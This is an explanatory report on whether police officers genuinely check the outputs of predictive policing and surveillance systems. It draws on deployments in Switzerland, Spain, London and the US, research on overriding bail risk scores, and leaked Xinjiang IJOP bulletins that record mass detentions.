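# Do police officers really supervise predictive policing systems? Evidence from deployed systems

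## What is predictive policing, and what would supervising it involve?

Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to identify likely targets for police attention, whether places, times or people. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) gives roughly this definition, which covers a wide range of software, from programs that highlight squares on a map to programs that rank people by name. Police forces mostly describe these programs as aids to an officer, who makes the final decision. It is hard to find out how much the officer really decides, because officers often end with the same click whether or not they checked the output carefully.

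On a Monday morning in the summer of 2016, an officer at a Swiss police station loaded the weekend's burglary reports for the whole city into a notebook computer and ran PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), a German program that forecasts burglaries. Egbert and Leese (2021) describe this in *Criminal Futures*, their book on three years of fieldwork with German and Swiss police. PRECOBS is based on the assumption that most burglars are professionals who, after succeeding in a neighbourhood, soon strike there again and then move on. It uses only the time, method, stolen goods, housing type and address of each burglary. When these fit a preset pattern, the program issues an alert for the surrounding area. That morning's alerts covered the next 72 hours.

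The officer reviewed the data behind each alert. He dismissed one because the burglary seemed to him to result from relationship troubles and was probably a one-off. He confirmed the others and wrote a short memo for each, with a colour-coded risk map and recommended measures. The memos went to central planning and then to local stations. Patrols would pay extra attention to those areas, and perhaps set up traffic controls or check people, hoping to deter or catch a burglar.

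Each PRECOBS alert was a flag, an output that marks a person, place, vehicle or face as needing police attention. A flag that comes with an instruction to act, such as "patrol this square", is a directive, and the memos were at least partly directives. The officer was the operator, the person who receives a flag and must decide what to do about it. When he rejected the alert about the troubled relationship, he made an override, a decision to change or reject a system's output.

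The officer was also supervising when he confirmed alerts, because Egbert and Leese report that he double-checked every one. If he had confirmed them without checking, just because PRECOBS had produced them, that would have been deference. One common cause of deference is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs as a formality without checking them, need not involve any faith in the machine. An officer can sign off flags he privately thinks are worthless because the form requires a signature.

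He was also only the first operator in the chain. The planners, the station chiefs and finally the patrol officers all had decisions to make, but they saw only the alerts he had let through. Each could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked them.

### Four kinds of system

The most common predictive policing systems are crime maps. They forecast where and when crime is likely, which is usually called place-based prediction, and they rely mostly on the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The officer sees a map with a few areas marked on it. ResourceRouter, a current American product, directs patrols to the highest-risk areas in each shift and offers officers a menu of activities to choose from on arrival, according to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Fact Sheet* (2023). The company says in its *ResourceRouter FAQs* that it uses no arrest records, social media or personal data,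 and that it limits how long and how often officers patrol the same spot. This leaves the officer with fairly modest decisions about whether to go, how long to stay and what to do there.

The forecast for a marked square is difficult to check, though. If the patrol arrives and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared the burglar off. Egbert and Leese point out that this kind of prevention works largely through police being visible, and that patrols might never see a criminal. Officers on the street therefore get almost no feedback on whether the map was accurate.

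Person-based prediction ranks named people by their risk of offending or of being harmed. The inputs are typically age, past arrests and earlier reports of violence, sometimes with answers that an officer collects in an interview. For much of the 2010s, Chicago's police kept a list that scored people on their chance of being involved in a shooting, as gunman or as victim. In Spain, police who take a report of violence by a partner or former partner fill in a questionnaire, and the VioGén system returns a risk level. The officer sees a number or a level, and may decide whether to visit, warn, protect or investigate the person. In VioGén, the officer may also change the level. But the same officer has supplied the answers behind it, so one who expects to disagree with the result could answer differently to get another one, and nobody would record an override.

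Face-recognition alerts flag people who are physically present. The Metropolitan Police in London puts photographs of people it is looking for on a watchlist. Software converts each photograph and every face that passes the camera into sets of numbers, then scores how similar they are. If the score exceeds a threshold (0.64 since July 2024), the software raises an alert. In a judgment on the force's policy, the High Court (2026) set out the next steps. Specially trained officers assess the images and decide whether the match is "viable" and whether to act on it. They must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have produced the alert. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, and should not by itself be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. However, the same passage sets out a "general expectation" that officers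 will approach the person once they have assessed the match, although they can decide not to.

The last kind is the integrated surveillance platform, which combines many databases and sensors and sends flags to officers. The US Border Patrol runs one that tracks cars. Cameras read number plates, and an algorithm flags an unusual "pattern of life" based on where a vehicle has come from, where it is going and which route it took. Tau and Burke (2025) report in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that federal agents inspect the flag and, if it interests them, may ask local police to stop the car.

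In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled over a pickup truck and trailer for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop and told police that the vehicle could contain contraband. In such a case, the local officer is told what the vehicle looks like and what it is suspected of carrying. He decides whether to make the stop, what traffic offence to cite and whether to ask for a search. He may never learn why the algorithm flagged the vehicle, and the request may look like an ordinary tip from a colleague. Tau and Burke could not establish exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

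### What real supervision would need

Meaningful human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, check, reject and correct what a system recommends. This ability depends on four conditions, and it's easy to meet some of them without the others.

The operator needs the authority to refuse. The Swiss officer had it, since he dismissed an alert and the memo for it never went out. A patrol officer whose sergeant has assigned the square has less authority to refuse, even if the vendor promises human judgment. A default like the London one also weakens this authority, because the operator can still refuse but needs to explain why.

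Authority is of little use without information independent of the system. An officer who has only the score can accept it or guess. The data PRECOBS uses would not show that a relationship had gone wrong, so the officer had to find that elsewhere in the case or infer it. With a face match, the officer can compare the images by eye, but this relies on the same evidence the system used. A police record or an identity document is a better check. The deputy with a tip about a car can get independent information mostly after the stop, when an error has already done the driver some harm.

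Supervision also depends on having enough time to check what the system flags. Someone reviewing one weekend's burglaries can reread each file, but an officer who receives a face-recognition alert has, at best, until the person walks out of reach. As the number of flags grows, the time available to check each one gradually shrinks too.

The last condition is that officers can disagree without penalty, including penalties subtler than outright punishment. In a SoundThinking announcement about growing sales of ResourceRouter, a division chief in South Bend, Indiana, praises tools that let supervisors track the completion of directed patrols in real time. An officer who stays away because they think the map is wrong will therefore be recorded as not completing the patrol. Removing this log would not clearly help, because an auditor would need it to find out whether anyone questions the map.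 Officers probably also face more blame for wrongly dismissing a risk score than for wrongly following one. If an officer dismisses a high score and the person goes on to kill someone, the officer's name is on the dismissal, whereas some of the blame for following a wrong score falls on the system.

Meeting all four conditions makes supervision possible but doesn't guarantee it. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, borrows the term "cognitive misers" from social psychology for people who save effort by taking mental shortcuts. An officer with full authority, good information, enough time and a tolerant boss may still approve the system's output without checking it.

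### How supervision fails

Officers can act on a wrong flag. In February 2024 the London system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). They let him go after looking at his brother's police record and a picture of his own passport on his phone. The officers' check caught the error, but the decisive part of it came after the stop. Whether that counts as supervision depends on whether the officers were meant to supervise the stop or the arrest.

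Officers can also ignore a correct flag. The map may mark the right street and nobody goes there, or the score may identify a woman in serious danger and the officer files it without acting. Critics of automation tend to worry less about this error, but it is worse for the victim. An officer who never reads an alert has not overridden it, because overriding is a decision. Joh describes research on early autopilots in which pilots ignored some of the new automated processes because they did not understand them. She uses the term "substitution myth" for the idea that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest of the job or the people doing it.

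Officers can also complete the check only on paper, by ticking a box that records a human decision when no one has examined the output. Outcomes do not reliably reveal this failure. If a system is right nine times in ten, an operator who approves everything unread is also right nine times in ten, and looks competent until someone examines the cases the system got wrong. A high acceptance rate (the share of outputs that operators leave unchanged or act on as given) is equally consistent with diligent review and with no review.

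The remedies work against each other. If a force trains its officers to trust the software more, they should ignore fewer warnings but, other things equal, make more wrongful stops. Requiring officers to justify every decision in writing may improve their decisions, or it may lead them all to paste in the same standard paragraph.

### From the first programmes to 2026

The term "predictive policing" became popular in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of police in Los Angeles, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. As the R Street Institute recounts, the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven police agencies to develop models in 2009. In 2011 it backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated. PredPol, a company that grew out of work between the Los Angeles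 police and a university professor, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to property crime. By 2020 its program was the most widely used of its kind in the United States. Los Angeles dropped it that year, shortly after Chicago abandoned its list of people at risk of shootings.

Other countries took different routes. Spain launched VioGén in 2007, before the American term caught on. German and Swiss forces, which had stricter data-protection law, mostly kept to maps. Egbert and Leese studied 11 of these forces between 2016 and 2019, and six used PRECOBS at some point. In about 2016, police in Xinjiang, in western China, began using a platform that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and sent officers the names of people to investigate. London's police began using live face recognition in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. The High Court upheld their current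 policy on it in April 2026.

All four kinds still exist. Amnesty International UK's *UK police forces supercharging racism* (2025) counted at least 33 British forces that had used predictive or profiling systems; 32 of them had used systems that focus on places. The British government plans to roll out a crime map of England and Wales by 2030 that can predict theft and violence, and Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* (2026) reports a further proposal to use prediction to identify the 1,000 most dangerous men. In the United States, Border Patrol units now analyse people's financial activity as well as their driving and pass tips to local police, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026). In one resulting stop, the officer could cite an obstructed number plate while the financial analysis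 stayed hidden, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* (2026).

Britain is also paying for 40 new live facial recognition units and a national facial recognition system. A new centre, PoliceAI, is to publish a register of the AI that police use. The government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists what the register should cover, including what each tool does, why police use it, the risks and how forces reduce them. The list does not so far include how often officers reject a tool's output, and officials are still working out the details of disclosure.

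## How can records show whether officers are checking?

The easiest figure to take from a police database is the acceptance rate. Spanish police, for example, leave about 95% of VioGén's scores unchanged. That rate could result from careful review or from no review at all.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong, and officers change 50 scores. The acceptance rate is 95% whichever scores they change, so it doesn't show whether they are catching errors. If they change exactly the 50 wrong scores, supervision is perfect. If they pick 50 at random, they will on average catch 2.5 errors and change 47.5 scores that were correct. If a score can only be "high" or "low", each change to a correct score creates a new error, and the force ends up with an average of 95 wrong scores, compared with 50 if officers had approved everything unread.

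The acceptance rate cannot separate these cases because it depends on both the share of wrong outputs that officers override (H) and the share of right outputs that they override (F). If 5% of outputs are wrong, the overall override rate is 0.05 × H + 0.95 × F. This rate is 5% under perfect supervision, where H is 100% and F is zero. It is also 5% when officers override at random, with H and F both at 5%, and for many other combinations of H and F.

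If the error rate is known, the acceptance rate limits how many errors officers could have caught. Each correction requires a change, so if officers had changed only 10 of the 1,000 scores, at least 40 of the 50 errors would have got through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), discussing AI-written software, points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the counts.

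### Spotting errors and being ready to disagree

An officer may override many wrong flags because he is good at spotting them, or because he overrides a lot of flags, right or wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and it separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

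In the theory's terms, sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is the general readiness to disagree. The usual measure of sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A result of zero means the officer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. The three imaginary officers below have a sensitivity of 1, and each reviews the same 1,000 scores.

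| Officer | Wrong scores overridden (of 50) | Right scores overridden (of 950) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to disagree | 8 | 22 | 97% |
| In between | 25 | 151 | 82% |
| Quick to disagree | 42 | 475 | 48% |

All three are equally good at spotting errors. If their sergeant tells them to be more sceptical, they will move down the table, catching more errors but also discarding many more correct scores. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences. It may be if they find women in danger whom the system scored as safe, and discarding correct scores leads to some unnecessary visits.

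*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that to notice a problem, an overseer must have the relevant information, spot it and interpret it correctly. Police may not have much useful information. Most British forces use a questionnaire known as DASH to judge the danger a victim of domestic abuse faces. Turner, Medina and Brown found that officers' risk predictions based on it were little better than random. A statistical model using the same answers did only modestly better, so much of the fault probably lies in the questionnaire.

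### Why hardly anyone knows these rates

Calculating H and F requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is difficult in policing, partly because police action changes the outcome, as when a patrol scares off a burglar. Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands of England and found that an arrest cut further calls over the next year by 51%. If a system had scored the arrested men as dangerous, an auditor who counted every year without another call as a false alarm would wrongly conclude that officers should have overridden the system in some of the cases where arrest helped most.

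The same problem is easier to see in court. A judge who detains a defendant will never learn whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that the records of released defendants who look similar on paper aren't a safe substitute, because the judge may have based the detention on a detail missing from the data.

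Police records also seldom show that someone was innocent. If officers search a car and find nothing, the database may show a stop with no arrest, which is equally consistent with an innocent driver and with well-hidden contraband. If the system wrongly scores a person or place as low-risk, the error comes to light only if someone reports a crime and police connect it to that person or place.

Many disagreements never enter the log as overrides, because officers who fill in a questionnaire such as VioGén's can express them through their answers. *Policing, Child Protection and Domestic Violence and Abuse (DVA)*, a summary by the British organisation Research in Practice, describes officers who avoided uncomfortable questions on the DASH form, improvised, or downgraded the risk where they felt no assessment was needed. Some logged overrides aren't disagreements about risk, since a sergeant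 may decline to send a car to a marked square because both cars are busy.

Agreement is just as ambiguous, since the Swiss officer double-checked every PRECOBS alert and still confirmed all but one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), says that officers in Durham, in northern England, frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending, and calls this a "classic case of automation bias". There is reason for caution about that claim. The officers may well have deferred to the tool, but they could also have reached their own view first and found that it usually matched the score. The paper doesn't report how often they overrode right scores and how often they overrode wrong ones.

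Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes when chance decides who handles each case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants with similar scores, the researchers tracked how misconduct changed as judges became more lenient, then extrapolated to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. From this they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that being stricter than the algorithm wouldn't by itself make a judge look worse at predicting.

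About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance. Both the good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor could not have told them apart from override rates alone. These estimates also depended on the extrapolation. When the researchers instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could only place the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

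A similar analysis might be possible with police. Amaral and colleagues were able to estimate the effect of arrests because call handlers assigned officers to cases partly at random. A force that also logged the scores and the officers' changes to them would have much of the data needed for this analysis.

### Better tests

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them officers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring this "seeded-fault catch rate" repeatedly. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Planting errors in live police work would be hard to defend, because someone could be stopped or left unprotected as a result. A force could plant them in a training exercise instead, or cancel each one before anyone acted on it. However, officers who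 expect a test may check more carefully than usual.

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ran such a test by accident. Its software gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff decided whether to investigate. The highest-risk cases were marked for compulsory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. A fault then fed the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores. Staff had declined to investigate 34% of all cases marked for compulsory investigation, and 43% of those marked by mistake because of the fault. So staff were quite willing to disagree with the software in general, and somewhat better than chance at spotting its mistakes.

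The staff did better when the fault had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They could still open the underlying records and had learned to do the job without a score, which probably helped. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score might have been inaccurate for the child.

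Blind second review is easier to run. Another officer judges a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's output or the first officer's decision. The sample has to include flags that the first officer accepted, because those are the ones that could have been rubber-stamped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of audit for cases where the operator agreed with the system. It also recommends making operators record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which would let a force see how often the recommendation changed an officer's mind. But agreement between two officers doesn't prove that either is right. If officers predict danger as poorly as Turner and colleagues found, they may agree because they are making the same mistake.

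The time an officer spends on each flag is easy to measure, but it is useful mainly when it is very short. An officer who approves a long case file in four seconds hasn't read it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may not have read it either. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire in American cities, and its employees review the algorithm's classifications. The Associated Press obtained a confidential document in which the company commits to classifying each sound in under a minute, which may be enough for a short recording. The company had said that its reviewers agreed with the algorithm more than 90% of the time in 2021, but neither figure shows whether they were right when they disagreed. In one case, the algorithm classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murder partly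 on ShotSpotter evidence, and he spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

Researchers can also compare cases just above and just below a score threshold. People who barely reach "high" are much like those who just miss it, so if officers treat the two groups very differently, the label is probably the cause. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a version of this method on bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there had long had access to each defendant's risk level, and in June 2011 the state also began recommending that they not demand money for bail if the risk was low or moderate. The risk level and the recommendation changed at the same threshold, so a simple comparison could not separate their effects. Albright instead measured how much the gap between the two sides had grown since before June 2011. After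 allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk level, she estimated that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

That is good evidence that the recommendation itself influenced judges, though it doesn't show whether their decisions got better. The method also works only when people make decisions both above and below the threshold, so it couldn't be used on London's face-recognition alerts. A face that scores below the threshold there triggers no alert, and officers have nothing to decide.

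### What each kind of evidence can show

Most police forces have not published tests like these, so much of the evidence comes from other sources. Leaked files weren't written for the public, so they can contain instructions, workloads and totals that an agency would never release, such as the weekly counts of flagged people in a police bulletin from Xinjiang. But a leak is rarely a fair sample, because whoever copied the files chose them or took what was within reach. A written order to investigate a flag also doesn't show that anyone did so carefully.

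Public-records requests can uncover contracts, policies and any statistics that a force already holds, but not a count of overrides that nobody logged. Vendors may also resist disclosure. ShotSpotter argued in court for more than a year that its reviewers' manual was a trade secret. Public defenders in Chicago, who could use subpoenas, a stronger tool than records requests, say they sent several and received only the manual.

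An auditor with access to individual files can also look for signs that officers checked the flags they accepted. But many audits cover things that are easier to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that a checklist can confirm that staff had training and that a stop button exists without showing whether anyone catches errors. Testing the staff would show this, but it is expensive, and the results may not apply in another workplace.

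Interviews are the best source on why officers accept or reject flags, including reasons they would never type into a form, but a poor source on how often they do so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on bail judges who said they weighed many factors but in practice relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Officers who say they always use their own judgement may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

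Ethnographers, who spend months watching people work, can see checks that leave no trace. If Egbert and Leese had not been in the room, the record of the Swiss burglary alert might have shown only a dismissal, with nothing about the troubled relationship. Albright notes that ethnographic studies have found a "decoupling" between how people are supposed to use algorithms and how they actually use them. But a researcher can watch only a few stations, and officers may be more diligent while being watched.

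Randomised trials are the strongest evidence on whether a system changes decisions. If chance determines which cases come with a recommendation, the two groups of cases should otherwise be alike. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows how randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes. The control group is important because people would often have made the recommended decision anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field trial of risk scores with judges, in which judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. These results are averages over many decisions, so they could come from judges who all gave the score a little weight, or from some who always followed it and others who never looked at it.

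## What do leaked files from Xinjiang show?

Police in Xinjiang use a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It supported a campaign against the region's Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, in which the authorities held up to a million people in "political education" camps without trial. Leaked documents record the orders officials received, what happened to some of the people IJOP flagged, and the notes officials wrote afterwards.

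On paper, officials had to check on anyone IJOP flagged before that person was sent to a camp. They had to visit the person, ask questions and report whether anything seemed suspicious.

### From a flag to a camp

Human Rights Watch's first report on IJOP, *China* (2018), traced the platform's data to security cameras, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and checkpoints where residents show identity cards. Officials also collected data by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 of them on regular visits to people's homes, where they recorded details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car. In early 2018 the campaign group obtained a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with IJOP, and it later hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it.

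Human Rights Watch's 2019 study *China's Algorithms of Repression* found that much of the system seemed to run on simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner, for example, an official has to investigate. Other rules picked out people who used more electricity than normal, stayed abroad "too long" or had a relative with a new phone number. A single rule could catch thousands of people at once. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), a secret briefing, reported at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card.

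The app reveals little about the calculations on IJOP's central servers. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reported on a leak from Landasoft, whose software powered IJOP. Administrators in Xinjiang also often rated people on a 100-point scale, deducting points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

When a rule matched, IJOP could send a "mission" to an official's phone. A mock example in the app's code names a suspicious man and orders the official to find out whether he still lives in Ürümqi, the regional capital, and to look into his family. Officials had to act on such leads the same day.

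A mission about electricity listed the dates and meter readings that had triggered it. After the visit, the official chose an explanation from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation", then recorded whether the police should investigate further. *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018), a technical audit by the security company Cure53, found fields named "isSuspicious" and "suspiciousInfo" in the code for a similar form about people who had stayed abroad. It also found that an official could correct a false alarm about electricity by entering the true meter reading. So the app allowed for an override, though Cure53 could not see what happened to reports after officials sent them.

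A "suspicious" mark could be enough to put someone in custody. In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), an official who worked with IJOP said that in the early days the village committee and the police would go and fetch anyone who received one. Officials could also weigh other information, such as how a person had behaved at compulsory study meetings. Neither prosecutors nor courts seem to have taken part in the decision. Officials at checkpoints had even less to decide, because the alert could come with an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

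Human Rights Watch found that the same app also rated how well officials fulfilled their tasks, let supervisors assign work and follow its progress, and logged an official's location whenever he submitted information. The group does not say how the app calculated the rating. If it was based on completed tasks, it would presumably favor an official who quickly selected "farmer" to explain a rise in someone's electricity use over one who took the time to investigate.

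### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the best figures on what happened to people after IJOP flagged them. The bulletin, dated 25 June, covers the previous seven days in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. In that week IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons". After "verification and handling work", officials criminally detained 706 of them, sent 15,683 to "education and training" (the camps) and put 2,096 under surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained".

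These four outcomes add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 people, or 1.7%, unaccounted for. These aren't necessarily people whom officials checked and cleared, because the prefecture figures in the English translation don't quite match the totals.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Criminally detained | Sent to camps | Under surveillance | "Temporarily unable to be detained" | No outcome given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
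| Kashgar | 16,354 | 0 | 11,165 | 1,033 | 4,156 | 0 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 | 2,475 | 0 | 237 | 28 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 85 | 737 | 825 | 825 | 124 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 | 1,306 | 290 | 290 | 415 |
| Sum of the rows | 24,612 | 706 | 15,683 | 2,148 | 5,508 | 567 |
| Total stated in the bulletin | 24,412 | 706 | 15,683 | 2,096 | 5,508 | 419 |

The prefectures' flags add up to 200 more than the stated total, and their surveillance figures to 52 more. Depending on which numbers are right, between 367 and 619 people (roughly 1.5% to 2.5%) have no recorded outcome. There are other signs of careless copying. The numbers 825 and 290 each appear under two different outcomes, and the translation assigns the second 825 to Kashgar, which already has a figure in that column, so the table gives it to Kizilsu, the only prefecture otherwise without one. Some or all of the 419 missing outcomes may therefore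 be clerical errors, but some of these people may have been dead or still waiting for a visit.

Kashgar's figures are more informative. They cover 16,354 people, about two-thirds of everyone flagged. The outcomes listed for these people add up exactly to that total, and none of them is release.

Officials had not cleared the 5,508 people they were "unable" to detain. The word suggests that officials wanted to detain them but could not yet do so. If that is right, about 90% of the people IJOP flagged that week were either in custody or due to be. Unless some of these people were already in custody, officials received the flags, carried out whatever checks they made and sent more than 15,000 people to camps within seven days.

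The committee complained that staff were neglecting verification because of six problems. Some people had moved away, some phones or identity documents did not match their users, others were using borrowed documents or those of the dead, and some people could not be traced. Public officials and students were "difficult to handle". The rough translation also mentions a serious "fearful mood", which could mean that staff shrank from a difficult task rather than feared their superiors.

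These complaints concern people whom staff could not find, identify or easily deal with, and none is about staff detaining harmless people. The committee called such cases "risks within risks" and ordered more searching, even where the person appeared to be dead or not to exist. Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, added a handwritten note telling prefectures to intensify their examinations and report back. Verification here seems to have meant mainly tracking people down, and much less checking whether IJOP had been right to suspect them.

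The committee let public officials clear the matter up with their employer and sign a guarantee if a check showed that they had broken no rules. It called for students to receive "criticism and education", with further action only if they "have problems". The bulletin contains no similar option for farmers or shopkeepers.

We can't tell from these numbers how carefully anyone checked. Officials may have visited all 15,683 people before sending them to camps, or hardly any. The bulletin also doesn't record what IJOP recommended for each person, so we can't calculate a true acceptance rate. The committee told prefectures to choose between detention, "education", interrogation and surveillance based on a person's tags, and to treat people with more tags more harshly. Nobody counted how many of the flags were wrong.

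The differences between prefectures suggest that local officials did have some say. Hotan sent 75% of the people flagged there to camps, and Kizilsu 28%. Hotan criminally detained about one in six, while Kashgar, with five times as many flags, criminally detained nobody. IJOP may have flagged different kinds of people in each place, but local leaders may also have had considerable freedom to choose what to do with a flagged person, as long as they did something.

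### What the checks found

The Aksu List, a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, names more than 2,000 people in the camps and gives the date and reason for each detention and the batch in which IJOP flagged them. According to Human Rights Watch, one woman, "Ms. T", was detained because IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry says she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017 and records their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said the police had interrogated Ms. T around the time of the detention and had asked specifically about this sister.

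So somebody probably did check this flag, and the calls it was based on did take place. The mistake was to treat a sister's phone calls as evidence of danger. An official who examined the phone records more carefully would only have confirmed that the calls happened.

Officials also detained people for studying the Quran without permission, using a file-sharing app, switching off their phones repeatedly or being "generally untrustworthy" and born after 1980. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, inciting or plotting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because they were related to someone else. Officials sent one man to a camp for further questioning because a check had not eliminated their suspicion of him.

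The Aksu List contains only people whom officials detained, so it can't show how many others they visited and left alone. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) analyses a similar file from Hotan that gives the reasons for interning 311 people. That file also contains assessments of whether they should stay in detention, so officials did review some cases, but only after detaining the person.

A police database from Ürümqi does include people whom officers cleared. The Intercept's *Revealed* describes 52 gigabytes of files from a Landasoft reporting tool, including officers' accounts of how they handled "pushes", IJOP's orders to investigate. One push concerned an offer of free travel in a chat group with many Muslim members. The police picked up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion". They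 still confiscated his phone and had local officials monitor his household, apparently because his eldest sister had joined a religious discussion group online.

In another investigation, officers looked into a young woman because she sometimes chatted with a school friend who had gone to study at Stanford University. They found no violation and cleared her, partly because she took an active part in community work and flag-raising ceremonies. Real supervision needs information from outside the phone records, and the officers used some here, but it was mostly evidence of loyalty. A less active person with the same friend might not have been cleared.

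In a third case, the police found "foreign obscure software" on the phone of Feng Siyu, a Chinese academic who had studied abroad. They noted that the software had come with the phone and that she did not use it, but she apparently still received a two-year prison sentence a few months later. An anthropologist told The Intercept that the authorities were probably more interested in her travel to the United States, her fluent Uyghur and her work at a folklore centre whose founder has since disappeared, in which case the software may have been little more than an excuse.

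A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu told it about a similar case. Police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone, and he explained that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. They asked for the phone's receipt, which she sent. Soon afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

In one Ürümqi neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, police searched 2,057 people's phones in a single week of April 2018, scanned 935 faces and reported "No suspects". Officers there could evidently report finding nothing. By then, though, the first wave of detentions had removed many of the people the authorities wanted, and police were struggling to find new violations.

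A tag in a police file did not always lead to detention. The Xinjiang Victims Database, a website that documents individual cases, compared tags from the Ürümqi files with its information on detentions. It estimates that 80–90% of people tagged "intelligence domestic-security focus person" were in detention in 2017 or later, compared with 15–25% of those tagged as relatives of people in security cases. These are police tags rather than IJOP flags, and the police may have tagged some people because they had already detained them. Even so, the gap makes it unlikely that every label led directly to detention.

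### Official denials, and whether the files are genuine

The Chinese authorities deny that anything like this happened. "There is absolutely no such thing as 'large-scale human rights violations,'" the Xinjiang government told Kang. It said that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, respects privacy and legal rights, and does not target any ethnic group. In an official statement quoted in ICIJ's *How China targets Uighurs one by one for using a mobile app*, the camps are vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism. (ICIJ is the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published the bulletins as part of a leak known as the China Cables.)

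The government's own figures make it hard to believe that the targeting was precise. In March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. According to the June 2017 bulletin, officials sent more people than that to camps from four prefectures in one week. The government could reply that the camps are for prevention and that the people in them needn't be terrorists, but that would mean IJOP's flags were not identifying terrorists either, and that the word "suspicious" covered a very large number of people who had committed no crime.

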